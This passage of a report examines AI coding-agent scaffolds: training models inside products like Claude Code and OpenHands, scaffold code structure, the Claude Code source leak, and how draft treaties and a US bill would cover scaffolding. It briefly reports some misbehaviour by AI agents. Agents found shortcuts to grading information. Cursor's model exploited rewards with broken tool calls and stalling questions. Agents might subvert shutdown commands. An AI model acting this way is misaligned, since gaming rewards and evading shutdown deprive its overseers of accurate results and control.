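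Researchers can also train a model inside a coding agent that someone else built. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an open-source project from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, did this with Claude Code, OpenHands and OpenCode without changing how they work. Coding agents send requests to a model over a standard interface, which the team connected to its own server. The server passed each request to the model in training and recorded the exact tokens the model produced. The team also hid each coding project's version history and restricted network access, because agents had found shortcuts to information about the grading.

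Training on a random sample of the original task pool didn't improve the model. The screening model had failed every attempt at 72.7% of the tasks in that pool and solved another 13.4% every time, so few tasks could produce the mixed results that RL needs. For the main runs, the team kept 2,699 tasks that the screening model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts.

They trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B separately in each scaffold. The table gives its scores on SWE-bench Verified, along with those of the next Qwen model and KAT-Coder, which another team trained from that newer model.

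| Scaffold | Qwen3.5 before | Qwen3.5 after | Qwen3.6 | KAT-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 63.4% | 66.8% |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 60.6% | 64.8% |

Training raised the scores by 6.4, 5.8 and 9.4 points, more than the move to the next Qwen generation did. These figures probably slightly overstate the improvement, since the team reported each run's best benchmark score. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a similar open-source project with only about 3,500 lines of code. It used around 6,000 training examples to raise a smaller Qwen model's score on the same benchmark from 41.8% to 56.4%.

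### Whether the gains carry over to other scaffolds

If a model improves only in the scaffold it trained with, a change to that scaffold could undo the gain. KAT-Coder's scores suggest this can happen. It scored 3.4 points higher than Qwen3.6, the model it came from, in Claude Code but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. Du and colleagues couldn't determine the cause.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in one scaffold often learns to solve tasks only under that scaffold's conventions. For example, it may rely on the scaffold's prompts to reflect on its work, and plan poorly without them. KAT-Coder's developers therefore used several scaffolds in training, though the comparison with OpenHands suggests that this didn't fully solve the problem. *Harness-S* (2026) reports better transfer for a small Qwen model. The model's gains persisted in Claude Code and OpenClaw,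 another agent, but it scored lower there than in the training scaffold.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, found almost no gain from reinforcement learning (RL) across several scaffolds. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts from four scaffolds. Averaged over those scaffolds, two versions of RL added 0.48 and 0.77 points, while the best and worst scaffolds were 7.13 points apart. Neither version clearly improved the model in a fifth scaffold that it hadn't trained with. The model was weak, averaging between 2% and 9% depending on the scaffold, and the main runs replayed old attempts instead of collecting new ones as the model changed. The result shows that RL with several scaffolds doesn't guarantee a useful gain, but it is weak evidence about training on the scale of Cursor's.

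### Training on records of use

Scaffolds also keep records of what agents did, and developers can use the successful runs as training examples. Yao and colleagues did this with 3,000 transcripts in 2022. At Poolside, agents' coding runs now make up about three quarters of the fine-tuning data, or 40 billion tokens per pass. The company built many of the tasks from past changes to public software projects and had an open-source model work through them. It added 1.3 billion tokens of runs from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Poolside deliberately kept each scaffold's peculiarities in these records, such as how it compacts the context or starts sub-agents, and found that the variety helped its models generalise.

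Cursor also trains on its customers' sessions. The company argues that it can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer. It therefore turns customers' responses into rewards and produces a new version of the model every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary, this made users keep the agent's edits 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The model also learned to exploit the rewards, sometimes by making broken tool calls to avoid a penalty or by asking unnecessary questions to delay an edit that might score badly.

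A company may keep such records without planning to train on them, because it also needs logs to find bugs and resume sessions after a crash. During a training freeze, it could keep collecting them for those reasons and train on them once the freeze ended.

### Tuning the model and scaffold together

A company that controls both a model and its scaffold can adjust each to suit the other. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude's strengths, which would give the company an advantage that outsiders couldn't easily copy. They observed that Claude performs exceptionally well in Claude Code, but they can't tell from their data whether joint tuning is the reason.

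Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, tested joint tuning by alternating between training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and changing its scaffold, which began as mini-SWE-agent. The changes were to tools and to hooks, which are small programs that give the model feedback as it works. The team kept a change only if it raised the share of attempts that succeeded or the share that the trainer could learn from, without lowering the other. For example, when the model began to run fewer tests before submitting its work, despite having a testing tool and receiving reminders, the team revised the scaffold to run the relevant tests automatically as the model prepared its submission.

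Across three SWE-bench variants, the model and scaffold tuned together solved 44.9% of tasks on average. The same model solved 35.3% after ordinary RL in the original scaffold. Part of that difference came from written hints that the model received during training, so a fairer comparison uses two models that both had the hints:

| How the model trained | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
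|---|---|---|---|
| In the original scaffold | 38.3% | 41.5% | 3.2 |
| With the scaffold changing alongside it | 39.1% | 44.9% | 5.7 |

Joint tuning added 6.6 points (44.9 − 38.3). The jointly trained model scored 0.9 points higher even in the original scaffold, and the improved scaffold added 3.2 points to the model that had never trained with it. The remaining 2.5 points came from the fit between model and scaffold, since the improved scaffold helped the jointly trained model more than the other model. That difference was statistically significant across the three benchmarks combined.

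This is good evidence that joint tuning can work, but the experiment covers only one small model and one kind of task. The team trained each version only once, so another run might give a different split. Larger models may need less help from tools like these.

Commercial models show signs of a similar fit. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* reports that GPT models edit code less well without `apply_patch`, a command with its own format for changes, and attributes such preferences to training. A rival company can easily copy the command but can't alter GPT's parameters to suit a different command.

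### Agents that do AI research

Another AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, made the scaffold changes in that experiment. It read the records of attempts, identified recurring problems, and designed and wrote the new tools, work that researchers would otherwise do. The final average was 41.9% when the second pass through the training tasks used the tools from the first pass unchanged, and 44.9% when the agent revised them again before the second pass. A coding product that any programmer can use therefore added 3 points in a training experiment. The team didn't try GPT-5.6 Sol in other scaffolds, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from Codex.

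Poolside uses agents to design and run ablation experiments, monitor training runs and analyse the results. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes a scaffold made specifically for AI development, in which agents write software for training models. The agents must reproduce the results of a reference system exactly before trying to make the software faster. Agents can also work on scaffolds without any training. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to improve scaffolds and scored 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 5.6 points above the strongest baseline.

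A better scaffold for programmers would probably speed up AI research too, though not in proportion. If writing code takes half of a research project's time and a new scaffold halves that, the project takes three quarters as long. The experiments still need the same chips. A training freeze would stop many of those experiments, but agents could still write the software for later ones.

### Scaffold functions that move into the model

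Improvements also move from the scaffold into the model, as an Anthropic engineer describes in an account of a scaffold for building complete applications. The scaffold used three agents: a planner that expanded a short request into a specification, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that clicked through the finished application to look for faults. The generator built one feature at a time because earlier models lost track of long tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, the scaffold cost more than 20 times as much to run as a single agent, but it produced a working game, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the player's input.

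The engineer then tried to simplify the scaffold. Cutting most of it at once made the results worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one part at a time. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which could work coherently for longer, and the engineer deleted the sprints. The planner stayed, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed but checked the work only once, at the end. It was now an unnecessary expense for tasks that the new model handled reliably alone.

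Anthropic's account attributes the change to a better model and doesn't describe the training behind it. Cursor's report shows how a company can deliberately train such a function into a model. Cursor made compaction summaries part of each training attempt and also applied the attempt's final reward to them. If a summary omitted something important and the attempt failed, training made similar summaries less likely. Cursor found that this method led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than asking for summaries with a separate prompt.

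The experiment by Tang and colleagues directly measured how written hints affected training. Some hints explained why a certain kind of repair would work but didn't include the code. After training with these hints in the original scaffold, the model scored 38.3% without them, compared with 35.3% for a model that had never received any hints but had twice as many training attempts. Hints that nearly gave away the answer lowered the score to 32.7%, probably because the model had skipped steps that it later needed to do alone.

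Training did not make the tools unnecessary in the same way. When the team put the jointly trained model back in the original scaffold, its average score fell from 44.9% to 39.1%. Training can therefore remove the need for some scaffold code while making the model depend on other parts.

### The same code in a product and in a training run

For training, Du and colleagues used the same Claude Code program that a customer might use to fix a website. The checker, the trainer and the server that recorded the tokens were all outside it. *Polar* (2026) also treats the agent as a closed box, so its users don't have to change the agent's code. Someone reading only the agent's repository couldn't tell whether it was being used to train a model.

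The programmers who wrote it might not know either. Someone who improves the search tool in OpenHands for customers may also improve a training run at a company they have never heard of. Even a change that only makes the agent faster could help. In experiments by Du and colleagues, the trainer was waiting for attempts to finish 41% of the time with OpenHands and 66% with Claude Code. The connection is explicit at Poolside, which trains in the scaffold it ships, so any change to the product also changes the training.

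Product code isn't always the best choice for training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes commercial scaffolds as a poor fit for RL because they surround the agent loop with safeguards, fixed workflows and many instructions. The developers wrote small scaffolds for training instead. An inspector could identify such scaffolds more easily than product code, but a laboratory that wanted to avoid attention could train with an ordinary product.

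A scaffold developed during a training freeze could also make later training more effective. Tang and colleagues tested something close to this by improving the scaffold while the model's parameters stayed fixed, then training the model. It averaged 41.7%, compared with 38.3% when trained in the original scaffold. That improvement is about half the gain from tuning the scaffold and model together, although some of it came from having better tools during the test.

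## Why scaffold code is hard to separate from general software

A rule that restricts scaffolding but leaves other software alone needs a way to tell the two apart. Scaffolds contain only a little code that no other program would need, and programmers have mixed it with code that could belong to almost any application.

### OpenHands, module by module

OpenHands is a good test case because its source is public and its developers recently split it into separate modules. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the new version. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, places OpenHands among the medium-sized ones, at roughly 80,000 to 110,000 lines.

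The table sorts its main parts by whether they would be useful in a program that has no model.

| Part | What it does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Runs commands and moves files | General software |
| Agent server | Lets other programs control a session over a network | General software |
| Event log | Saves each step so that a session can resume after a crash | General software |
| Secret registry | Gives passwords to tools and hides them in the output | General software |
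| Confirmation policy | Decides when an action needs the user's approval | General software |
| Model interface | Sends requests to model providers | Thin link to a model |
| Tools | Edit files, run commands and so on | Mixed |
| Agent loop | Runs the model and acts on its tool calls | Specific to models |
| Condenser | Replaces old history with a summary | Specific to models |
| Skills | Add written guidance to the model's input | Specific to models |
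| Security analyser | Has the model rate the risk of each tool call | Specific to models |

The general-purpose parts of a scaffold are ordinary software. When OpenHands runs a command on the user's own machine, it does so with one line that calls `subprocess.run`, a standard Python function for starting another program. The model interface needs little code because the LiteLLM library handles the differences between more than 100 providers.

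The code does not divide into groups as neatly as the table does. Each tool combines a description for the model with a routine that does the work, and that routine might be a plain file editor that would work equally well without a model. Many entries in the event log also have a function that turns them into messages for the model, so even the crash-recovery code contains some AI-specific lines. A legal boundary between the groups would often split a single file.

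The rewrite that produced these modules is itself hard to classify as maintenance or capability research, because its effect on capability depended on the model. The team wanted OpenHands to be more reliable and easier to maintain. In a 15-day trial with real users, failures caused by OpenHands fell from 78 to 30 per 1,000 conversations. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.0% with both the old version and the new one, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 64.6% to 72.8%. The team attributes this gain to extended thinking, which the old design could not easily support and which lets the model reason at length before it acts.

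### How much of Claude Code depends on the model

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines about 512,000 lines of Anthropic's coding agent. It finds that the agent's core is a simple loop, much like the nine-line version earlier, and that most of the code is in the systems around that loop. It also cites an estimate that only 1.6% of the code is decision logic.

That number comes from community analysis, which Liu and colleagues place in the weakest of their three grades of evidence. It would amount to about 8,200 lines. The file that contains the agent loop has 1,729 lines, according to bits-bytes-nn's *Claude Code Exposed* (2026), or 0.3% of the total, so the share depends heavily on which other files are counted. Decision logic is also a narrower category than AI-specific code. Claude Code's compaction steps exist only because models have a limited context window,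 but someone could reasonably leave them out of a count of decision logic.

Counting by folder is more exact but doesn't solve the problem. Olson (2026), in *The Claude Code leak in four charts*, counted 512,664 lines of code, with about 180,000 (35%) in the largest folder, `utils`, and about 50,800 (10%) in the tools. Programmers usually use the name `utils` for general helper routines, but in Claude Code that folder also contains the permission rules and the code for the model that judges whether an action is safe. An inspector who exempted the folder because of its name would exempt some of the most AI-specific code in the product.

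Other coding agents follow the same pattern. Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the code in the commercial-scale systems handles things other than completing the task, such as safety, the user interface and extension support. About three fifths of OpenCode's non-test code is for its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and for connections for other programs. Codex has about 1.1 million lines, including a layer for live voice conversations.

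Much of the work on such a product may therefore have little effect on what the agent can do. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 programming tasks in a recent version of Claude Code and in one released a year earlier. The model solved 35 or 36 tasks with the recent version and 34 with the old one. The old version cost less than half as much per task, partly because it didn't turn on extended thinking by default. With only 45 tasks, the test could easily miss a modest improvement, and it can't measure whether the product became safer or more pleasant to use. Still, a rule that covered every change to Claude Code would have applied to all the work done between the two versions.

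### Shared libraries and tools

In about four million lines of code, Barbaste and colleagues found no coding agent that used a general agent framework, such as LangChain, to run. The developers had written their own loops and taken the rest from ordinary libraries. A rule that regulated agent frameworks instead of individual products would therefore miss every coding agent in the study.

These agents, for example, search code with ripgrep, a faster relative of grep, and tree-sitter, which code editors use to analyse the structure of a file. OpenHands checks tool arguments with Pydantic, a library that many web services use to check incoming data. Claude Code draws its terminal interface with React, which programmers mostly use for web pages. Someone who makes ripgrep faster also speeds up every agent that calls it, even if they have never used an agent.

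Whole programs can also become agent tools without being modified. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared 13 open-source coding agents. Every one that let the model choose its own actions gave it ways to read, search, edit and run code, which programmers already do with an editor and a terminal. OpenHands supplies a container that includes the Chromium web browser and a version of the VS Code editor. An agent that tests the online shop's checkout page can use the same browser as the shop's customers.

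Special tools for agents may also be easier to replace than they once were. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo did much worse without SWE-agent's editing command. In one experiment in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the researchers switched off Claude Code's editing tools and web search, so Claude Opus 5 had to make every edit through the shell. It solved 36 tasks in one run and 37 in another, at least as many as with the full set of tools. A ban on special editing tools would have made no measurable difference on these tasks, since practically every computer that programmers use comes with a shell.

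### Work for people that also helps agents

The instructions developers write for agents often resemble what they would write for a new colleague. According to *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025), the CLAUDE.md files in software projects contain style guides, descriptions of the folders, and the commands that build and test the program. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) also counts runbooks as part of the harness. Runbooks list operating procedures, common failures and recovery steps, and companies wrote them for their staff long before they had agents.

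Suppose the online shop writes a runbook for the employee who handles failures at night. A month later, it lets an agent read the runbook, and the agent starts to fix problems it previously couldn't. Like the shop's manual on dates, the runbook would fall under a rule based on results, although its author never meant to improve an AI system. The same applies to faster tests and clearer error messages, which help programmers and agents alike.

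A change for the user's comfort can also affect an agent's safety. Claude Code normally checks each part of a long shell command against a list of forbidden actions. According to security researchers cited by Liu and colleagues, these checks made the interface freeze on very long commands, so commands with more than 50 parts triggered a single general request for approval instead. This would look like a fix for a slow interface in a list of changes, but it also removed a safety check.

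### Scaffolds short enough to rewrite

Many features of a large scaffold are optional, so it is hard to restrict access to a basic one. The core of mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines, and Barbaste and colleagues end their study with a 90-line scaffold for readers to copy and adapt. A programmer who understands the agent loop could write something similar from memory in an afternoon.

In spring 2026, mini-SWE-agent's developers reported that this short scaffold scored at least 74% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.7% for Claude Code and 77.6% for OpenHands. The scores come from different models and dates, so they don't establish which scaffold is better, but they make it implausible that an agent needs hundreds of thousands of lines of code to fix ordinary bugs.

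The 100 lines are enough partly because mini-SWE-agent relies heavily on libraries. It uses LiteLLM to reach the model and Jinja, which web developers use to fill in page templates, to build its prompt. Without LiteLLM, a developer would need to write more code, but only enough to send a request over the internet and read the reply.

Large scaffolds are also becoming easier to write, because agents can write them. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself* quotes Boris Cherny, Claude Code's creator, as saying in March 2026 that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code". Anthropic hasn't defined how it measures this, and people still decide what to build. Even so, someone who lost access to one scaffold could use another to write a replacement.

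### How widely people use this code

Eight of the eleven agents in the source-code study support the Model Context Protocol, whose main toolkits have nearly half a billion downloads a month. A survey cited by Liu and colleagues found thousands of community-written servers, listed in 26 major directories.

The figures for individual agents are also large. A GitHub star is a bookmark that a user gives to a project.

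| Project | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | At least 16.9 million downloads a week from npm, a public store of JavaScript packages |
| Hermes, from Nous Research | About 212,000 stars within five months of release |
| OpenCode | About 184,000 stars |
| Gemini CLI, from Google | About 105,000 stars |
| OpenHands | More than 64,000 stars and hundreds of contributors within 18 months |

The Claude Code figure comes from Amplifying's *Claude Code vs Hermes Agent*, a third-party comparison. Barbaste and colleagues counted the stars for Hermes, OpenCode and Gemini CLI in July 2026. Amplifying also lists more than 300,000 businesses as Anthropic customers, though some may not use Claude Code. Automated systems inflate the download counts, and many people who star a project never run it. The numbers are evidence that copies of this code are on a great many machines, but they don't measure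 how many people write scaffolds or show which organisations employ them.

### The accidental release of Claude Code's source

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source, but it has to send customers the program because the scaffold runs on their computers. Like most companies with closed software, it sends a scrambled version that people can run but not easily read. On 31 March 2026, version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a debugging file that links the scrambled code to the original. TechSpot reported that the 59.8-megabyte file was enough to reconstruct the source.

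The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file, and copies appeared on GitHub within hours. One was forked (copied to other users' accounts) more than 41,500 times before Anthropic could respond, according to Olson. Anthropic attributed the release to human error in packaging and said it exposed no sensitive customer data. The company withdrew the package and sent more than 8,000 copyright takedown requests, according to pete-builds, a web page that followed the incident.

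Developers were already converting the code into other programming languages to avoid those requests. One project, Claw Code, rebuilt the design in Python and Rust and had about 100,000 GitHub stars within days. It describes itself as a clean-room version, which normally means its programmers didn't copy the original code. A company can search GitHub for copies of its files, but it's much harder to find and remove every program with the same design.

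Anthropic owned the code, had a strong commercial reason to protect it and acted quickly, but could not get it back. Olson describes a similar, earlier packaging mistake in February 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) notes that outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code. Rivals also openly copy parts of Claude Code. Between April and July 2026, Codex adopted its names for hooks and added a way to import a user's Claude Code sessions.

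The incident is strong evidence that a popular scaffold is hard to recall once it is public. It is weaker evidence about a ban on new research, because developers had already built the scaffold that leaked, whereas a laboratory that obeyed such a ban would have no new one to leak.

The people who copied the code also didn't get the model, because Claude's parameters stay on servers and a customer's computer only exchanges text with them. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the harm from a leaked scaffold depends on how closely it fits one model. A scaffold that works well only with Claude is of limited use to someone who runs another model, but a leak of one that works with any model could make many of them more capable. They suggest that companies could protect a scaffold by making it rely on services that outsiders can't use. Codex already does its compaction on OpenAI's servers, though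 a developer who copied the rest could write a simpler replacement. The number of forks shows interest in Claude Code, but we can't tell from it whether the code improved any other model.

### Parts that an inspector could recognise

Some parts of a scaffold have no real counterpart in other software, such as the system prompt, which consists of instructions to a model. Compaction code, which shortens the context, is nearly as easy to recognise. Claude Code can run five compaction steps before each model call, starting with simple measures such as replacing very long tool results with references and ending with a model-written summary of the conversation. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues report that OpenHands' default condenser cut the cost of using models by up to half with no loss of performance. That saving would make work on the condenser count as capability research.

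Planning methods can also be distinguishable from general software. Moatless Tools, one of the agents that Rombaut examined, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The agent tries several possible repairs, scores the results and uses the scores to decide which to pursue further. The benchmark-specific scaffolds on the HAL leaderboard are also easy to identify. A drafter could restrict work on planners and benchmark-specific scaffolds without affecting ripgrep or React. The small share of AI-specific code makes this easier, since an inspector would review thousands of lines instead of half a million.

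It may also be possible to define a scaffold as a whole. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, including a loop that adapts to results and control over the agent's actions. Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and three other coding agents meet them. A plugin that only suggests the next few words of code does not, because it keeps no record of a task. According to the paper, testing known harnesses can only confirm the definition, so borderline products matter more. Even a perfect definition would apply to the whole program, so fixing Claude Code's login screen would also count as work on a harness.

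A list of restricted methods would be narrower but would need frequent revision. Rombaut found seven approaches to compaction among the 13 agents, 11 of which combined several basic control methods. A developer whose planner was on the list could split it into smaller routines or replace it with an unlisted method.

The parts of a scaffold that are easiest to recognise may not matter most. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which an automated system improved a scaffold that began with only a shell. When Lin's team tested the components separately, the improvement came from the tools, the long-term memory and the middleware, which is code that runs between the model and its tools. The new system prompt did not help by itself. Developers are also moving some rules for agents' behaviour from written prompts into configuration files, where an inspector would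 find them alongside settings for colours and keyboard shortcuts.

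## What proposed bans on AI research say about scaffolding, and how compliance would be checked

Programmers have to infer whether a proposed ban would cover a new search tool or planner from clauses about training methods, AI "paradigms" and dangerous capabilities. One draft treaty exempts most scaffolding through a definition, but its revised version is less clear. A bill in the US Congress could outlaw some of the coding agents that programmers already use.

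### The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI, built with anything like current methods, would lead to human extinction. The draft treaty on the book's website would limit training, require monitoring of large groups of AI chips and restrict research. Article VIII lists five kinds of restricted research, three of which concern AI chips or training on distributed and consumer hardware. The two that matter for scaffolding are improvements to "methods used to create frontier models" and research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning.

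The clause on frontier models covers improvements to the methods used to create them, if those improvements would raise a model's capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient. *Article II* defines these methods to include model architectures, data curation, data generation, training algorithms and post-training. The definition "does not include methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model", with prompting as the example. Without the limit to methods used to create models, the clause would cover a great deal of scaffolding, such as OpenHands' condenser, which makes a model cheaper to use.

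On a plain reading, this exempts SWE-agent's commands, the tree search in LATS, compaction and the Model Context Protocol, since none of them changes a model's parameters. A laboratory that had to stop training could move its researchers to scaffolding without breaking the treaty.

The exemption is less clear when a scaffold contributes to training. Poolside fine-tunes its models on billions of tokens recorded while agents worked in OpenHands and other scaffolds. Those scaffolds didn't change the model that ran in them, but they generated training data, and the treaty lists data generation as a covered method. One could read the treaty as restricting scaffold research that serves training and exempting the same research when it serves a product. An inspector would then have to find out why somebody wrote the code, because the code might be identical in both cases.

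The exemption could also change. The research division of a new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, could redefine restricted research as conditions change. If scaffolds began to improve old models quickly, the agency could restrict work on them without a new treaty. It would class restricted research as either "controlled", which governments monitor, or "banned", which they have to prevent. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research, so if work on agent loops were banned, a university course on them might have to close.

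### Planners without machine learning

The exemption applies only to the phrase "methods used to create frontier models". The clause on paradigms beyond machine learning doesn't contain that phrase, so the exemption doesn't limit it. That clause also doesn't require the research to improve anything.

Suppose the online shop's programmer invents a planner for moving stock between warehouses. It uses hand-written rules to search through possible sequences of steps, then gives the best one to a language model to carry out. *Article II* defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions". The planner fits that definition, and since nobody trained it, it isn't machine learning. Taken literally, the treaty would restrict research on this planner but not on a prompt that makes the model write the same plan.

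There are good reasons not to take the clause so literally. A paradigm usually means a whole approach to building AI, and this planner is a small part of a system that otherwise depends on machine learning. The opening words of *Article VIII* also limit its purpose to stopping research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities or makes the treaty harder to enforce, and a stock planner does neither.

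A general-purpose planner is a harder case. Moatless Tools, a coding agent, uses tree search to choose among possible repairs. A footnote to the article describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a poor fit for the modern scheme of pre-training, post-training and inference (running a trained model). AlphaGo chose its moves with a similar tree search, guided by trained networks. The drafters therefore knew of systems that combine hand-written search with machine learning, but the clause doesn't settle whether better search around a trained model counts as a new paradigm, so the agency's research division would have to decide.

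### The November 2025 version

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a revised draft agreement with notes on each article. It comes from a team at MIRI, an institute that advocates a halt. The draft would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and require approval for those above $10^{22}$. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

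They want to restrict research because better methods would undermine these limits. By the estimate they cite, the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, the number of H100s that could do the work of the original 16 would be

$$\frac{16}{3^3} \approx 0.6$$

Inspectors can't monitor every computer with a single powerful chip. This is not a direct reason to restrict scaffolding, because a better scaffold doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. But Scher and colleagues also worry about major innovations that make much better use of inference, and LATS is an attempt at such an innovation.

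The revised Article VIII is narrower than the original. It covers improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute required, but it no longer covers more efficient deployment or use. It also permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, if that research doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. The shop's stock planner would be legal. An all-purpose coding agent such as Codex is harder to classify, since people use it for web pages, accounting scripts and AI research.

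The notes on the same article describe a much broader ban, which would need to cover all research that might increase AI capabilities, including "advances in the algorithms used in pre-training, post-training, and inference". The notes do not exclude LATS and majority voting, which are also algorithms for using a trained model, though "inference" could mean only the calculations inside a model as it produces text.

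Drafters' notes would normally carry less weight than the text that governments sign, and that text doesn't fully exempt scaffolding. It restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and training methods are only one item on its list of what this includes. A scaffold that brought a large enough general improvement could fall under the article even if it isn't on the list.

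The revised definitions keep the parameter exclusion word for word, but the revised Article VIII no longer uses the term it qualifies. The exclusion may be left over from the earlier draft. A scaffold developer could still cite it as evidence of what the drafters intended, or argue that a scaffold isn't a training method, but would no longer have an explicit exemption from the ban. MIRI's *Summary*, published later, describes the same agreement and repeats the clause on training methods. It omits the exclusion, but it is a short overview that also omits most of the definitions.

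Hand-written planners are less likely to be restricted under this version. The notes say the agreement might restrict "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, which relies on hand-written rules) if research on it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The book's treaty would restrict research on a new paradigm whether or not it seemed likely to lead there.

The definition of restricted research could still change quickly, and a company that sells scaffolds could suddenly find its development work illegal. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the definition immediately for up to thirty days. A longer change would need approval from an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

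The agreement could also bring scaffolds under inspection through its rules on training. Anyone planning a run above $10^{22}$ FLOP would have to submit all the training code and use only methods on an approved list. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the scaffold its customers use, so that scaffold was arguably part of the training code. A similar run above the threshold would give inspectors a reason to read the product's source code. A company could still train a model in its scaffold without approval if the run was below the threshold and used existing methods.

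### An earlier draft with a global compute cap

An earlier draft treaty, which centres on a global cap on training compute, has a broader definition. It defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI techniques that reduces the resources needed to develop advanced AI or improves AI capabilities. SWE-agent would count, because it greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score without changing the model.

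But none of the treaty's obligations uses the term. The treaty would ban AI systems above a compute limit, initially $10^{24}$ FLOP, and wouldn't restrict research into better methods. Instead, governments would review the limit at least once a year. The draft names new prompting techniques as one reason dangerous systems may need less compute over time.

Under this treaty, a programmer could publish a better scaffold, and governments might respond by lowering the cap on training compute. The burden would then fall on the companies that train models rather than the much larger number of people who write scaffolds. But governments would need to know how much extra training compute would give the same improvement as the scaffold, and estimates are too uncertain for that. A lower cap also would not affect existing models, which a new scaffold can improve the day it comes out.

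The treaty separately bans human-level AI, regardless of compute, and its definition of AI includes software agents. If a scaffold let an old model match people across a wide variety of intellectual tasks, the resulting agent would be illegal even though both the model and the research had been legal.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced this bill on 3 September 2026, before releasing its text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. The full text is now public as Senate bill S. 5493. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

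Sanders and Casar's early September summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any AI system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Adding a basic scaffold is one of the easiest modifications. A model that fell short by itself could therefore count as superintelligent because of a scaffold that someone might write later, and its developer would be breaking the law.

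The summary doesn't define "easily". A regulator could call Anthropic's three-agent scaffold for building applications an easy modification because it needed no training, or a difficult one because few teams could have designed it. Either way, the regulator would have to estimate what the best future scaffold could do.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary in a libertarian magazine, describes the bill that the sponsors later introduced. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even for internal use. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another involves getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

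Agents are more likely than bare models to have such traits. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used Codex to revise the tools in a training experiment. Agents are also more likely to be able to subvert shutdown commands. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gave this as an example of a dangerous ability that the law would ban. Connecting a permitted model to a scaffold for AI research might therefore create an illegal system.

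How much the scaffold matters depends on how strictly officials interpret the traits. Reason notes that the sponsors described current models as able to automate research to build smarter AI, and concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories develop today. If officials agreed, the models would already be illegal and a rule about scaffolds would hardly matter. If they decided that current models fall just short, a better scaffold could make a legal product illegal. The penalties go up to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

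In November, Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The current bill uses that term once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would have to define it, and scaffolds would be hard to classify. The automated system in *TransHarness*, for example, produced a better agent but not a better model.

### Reviewing code and publications

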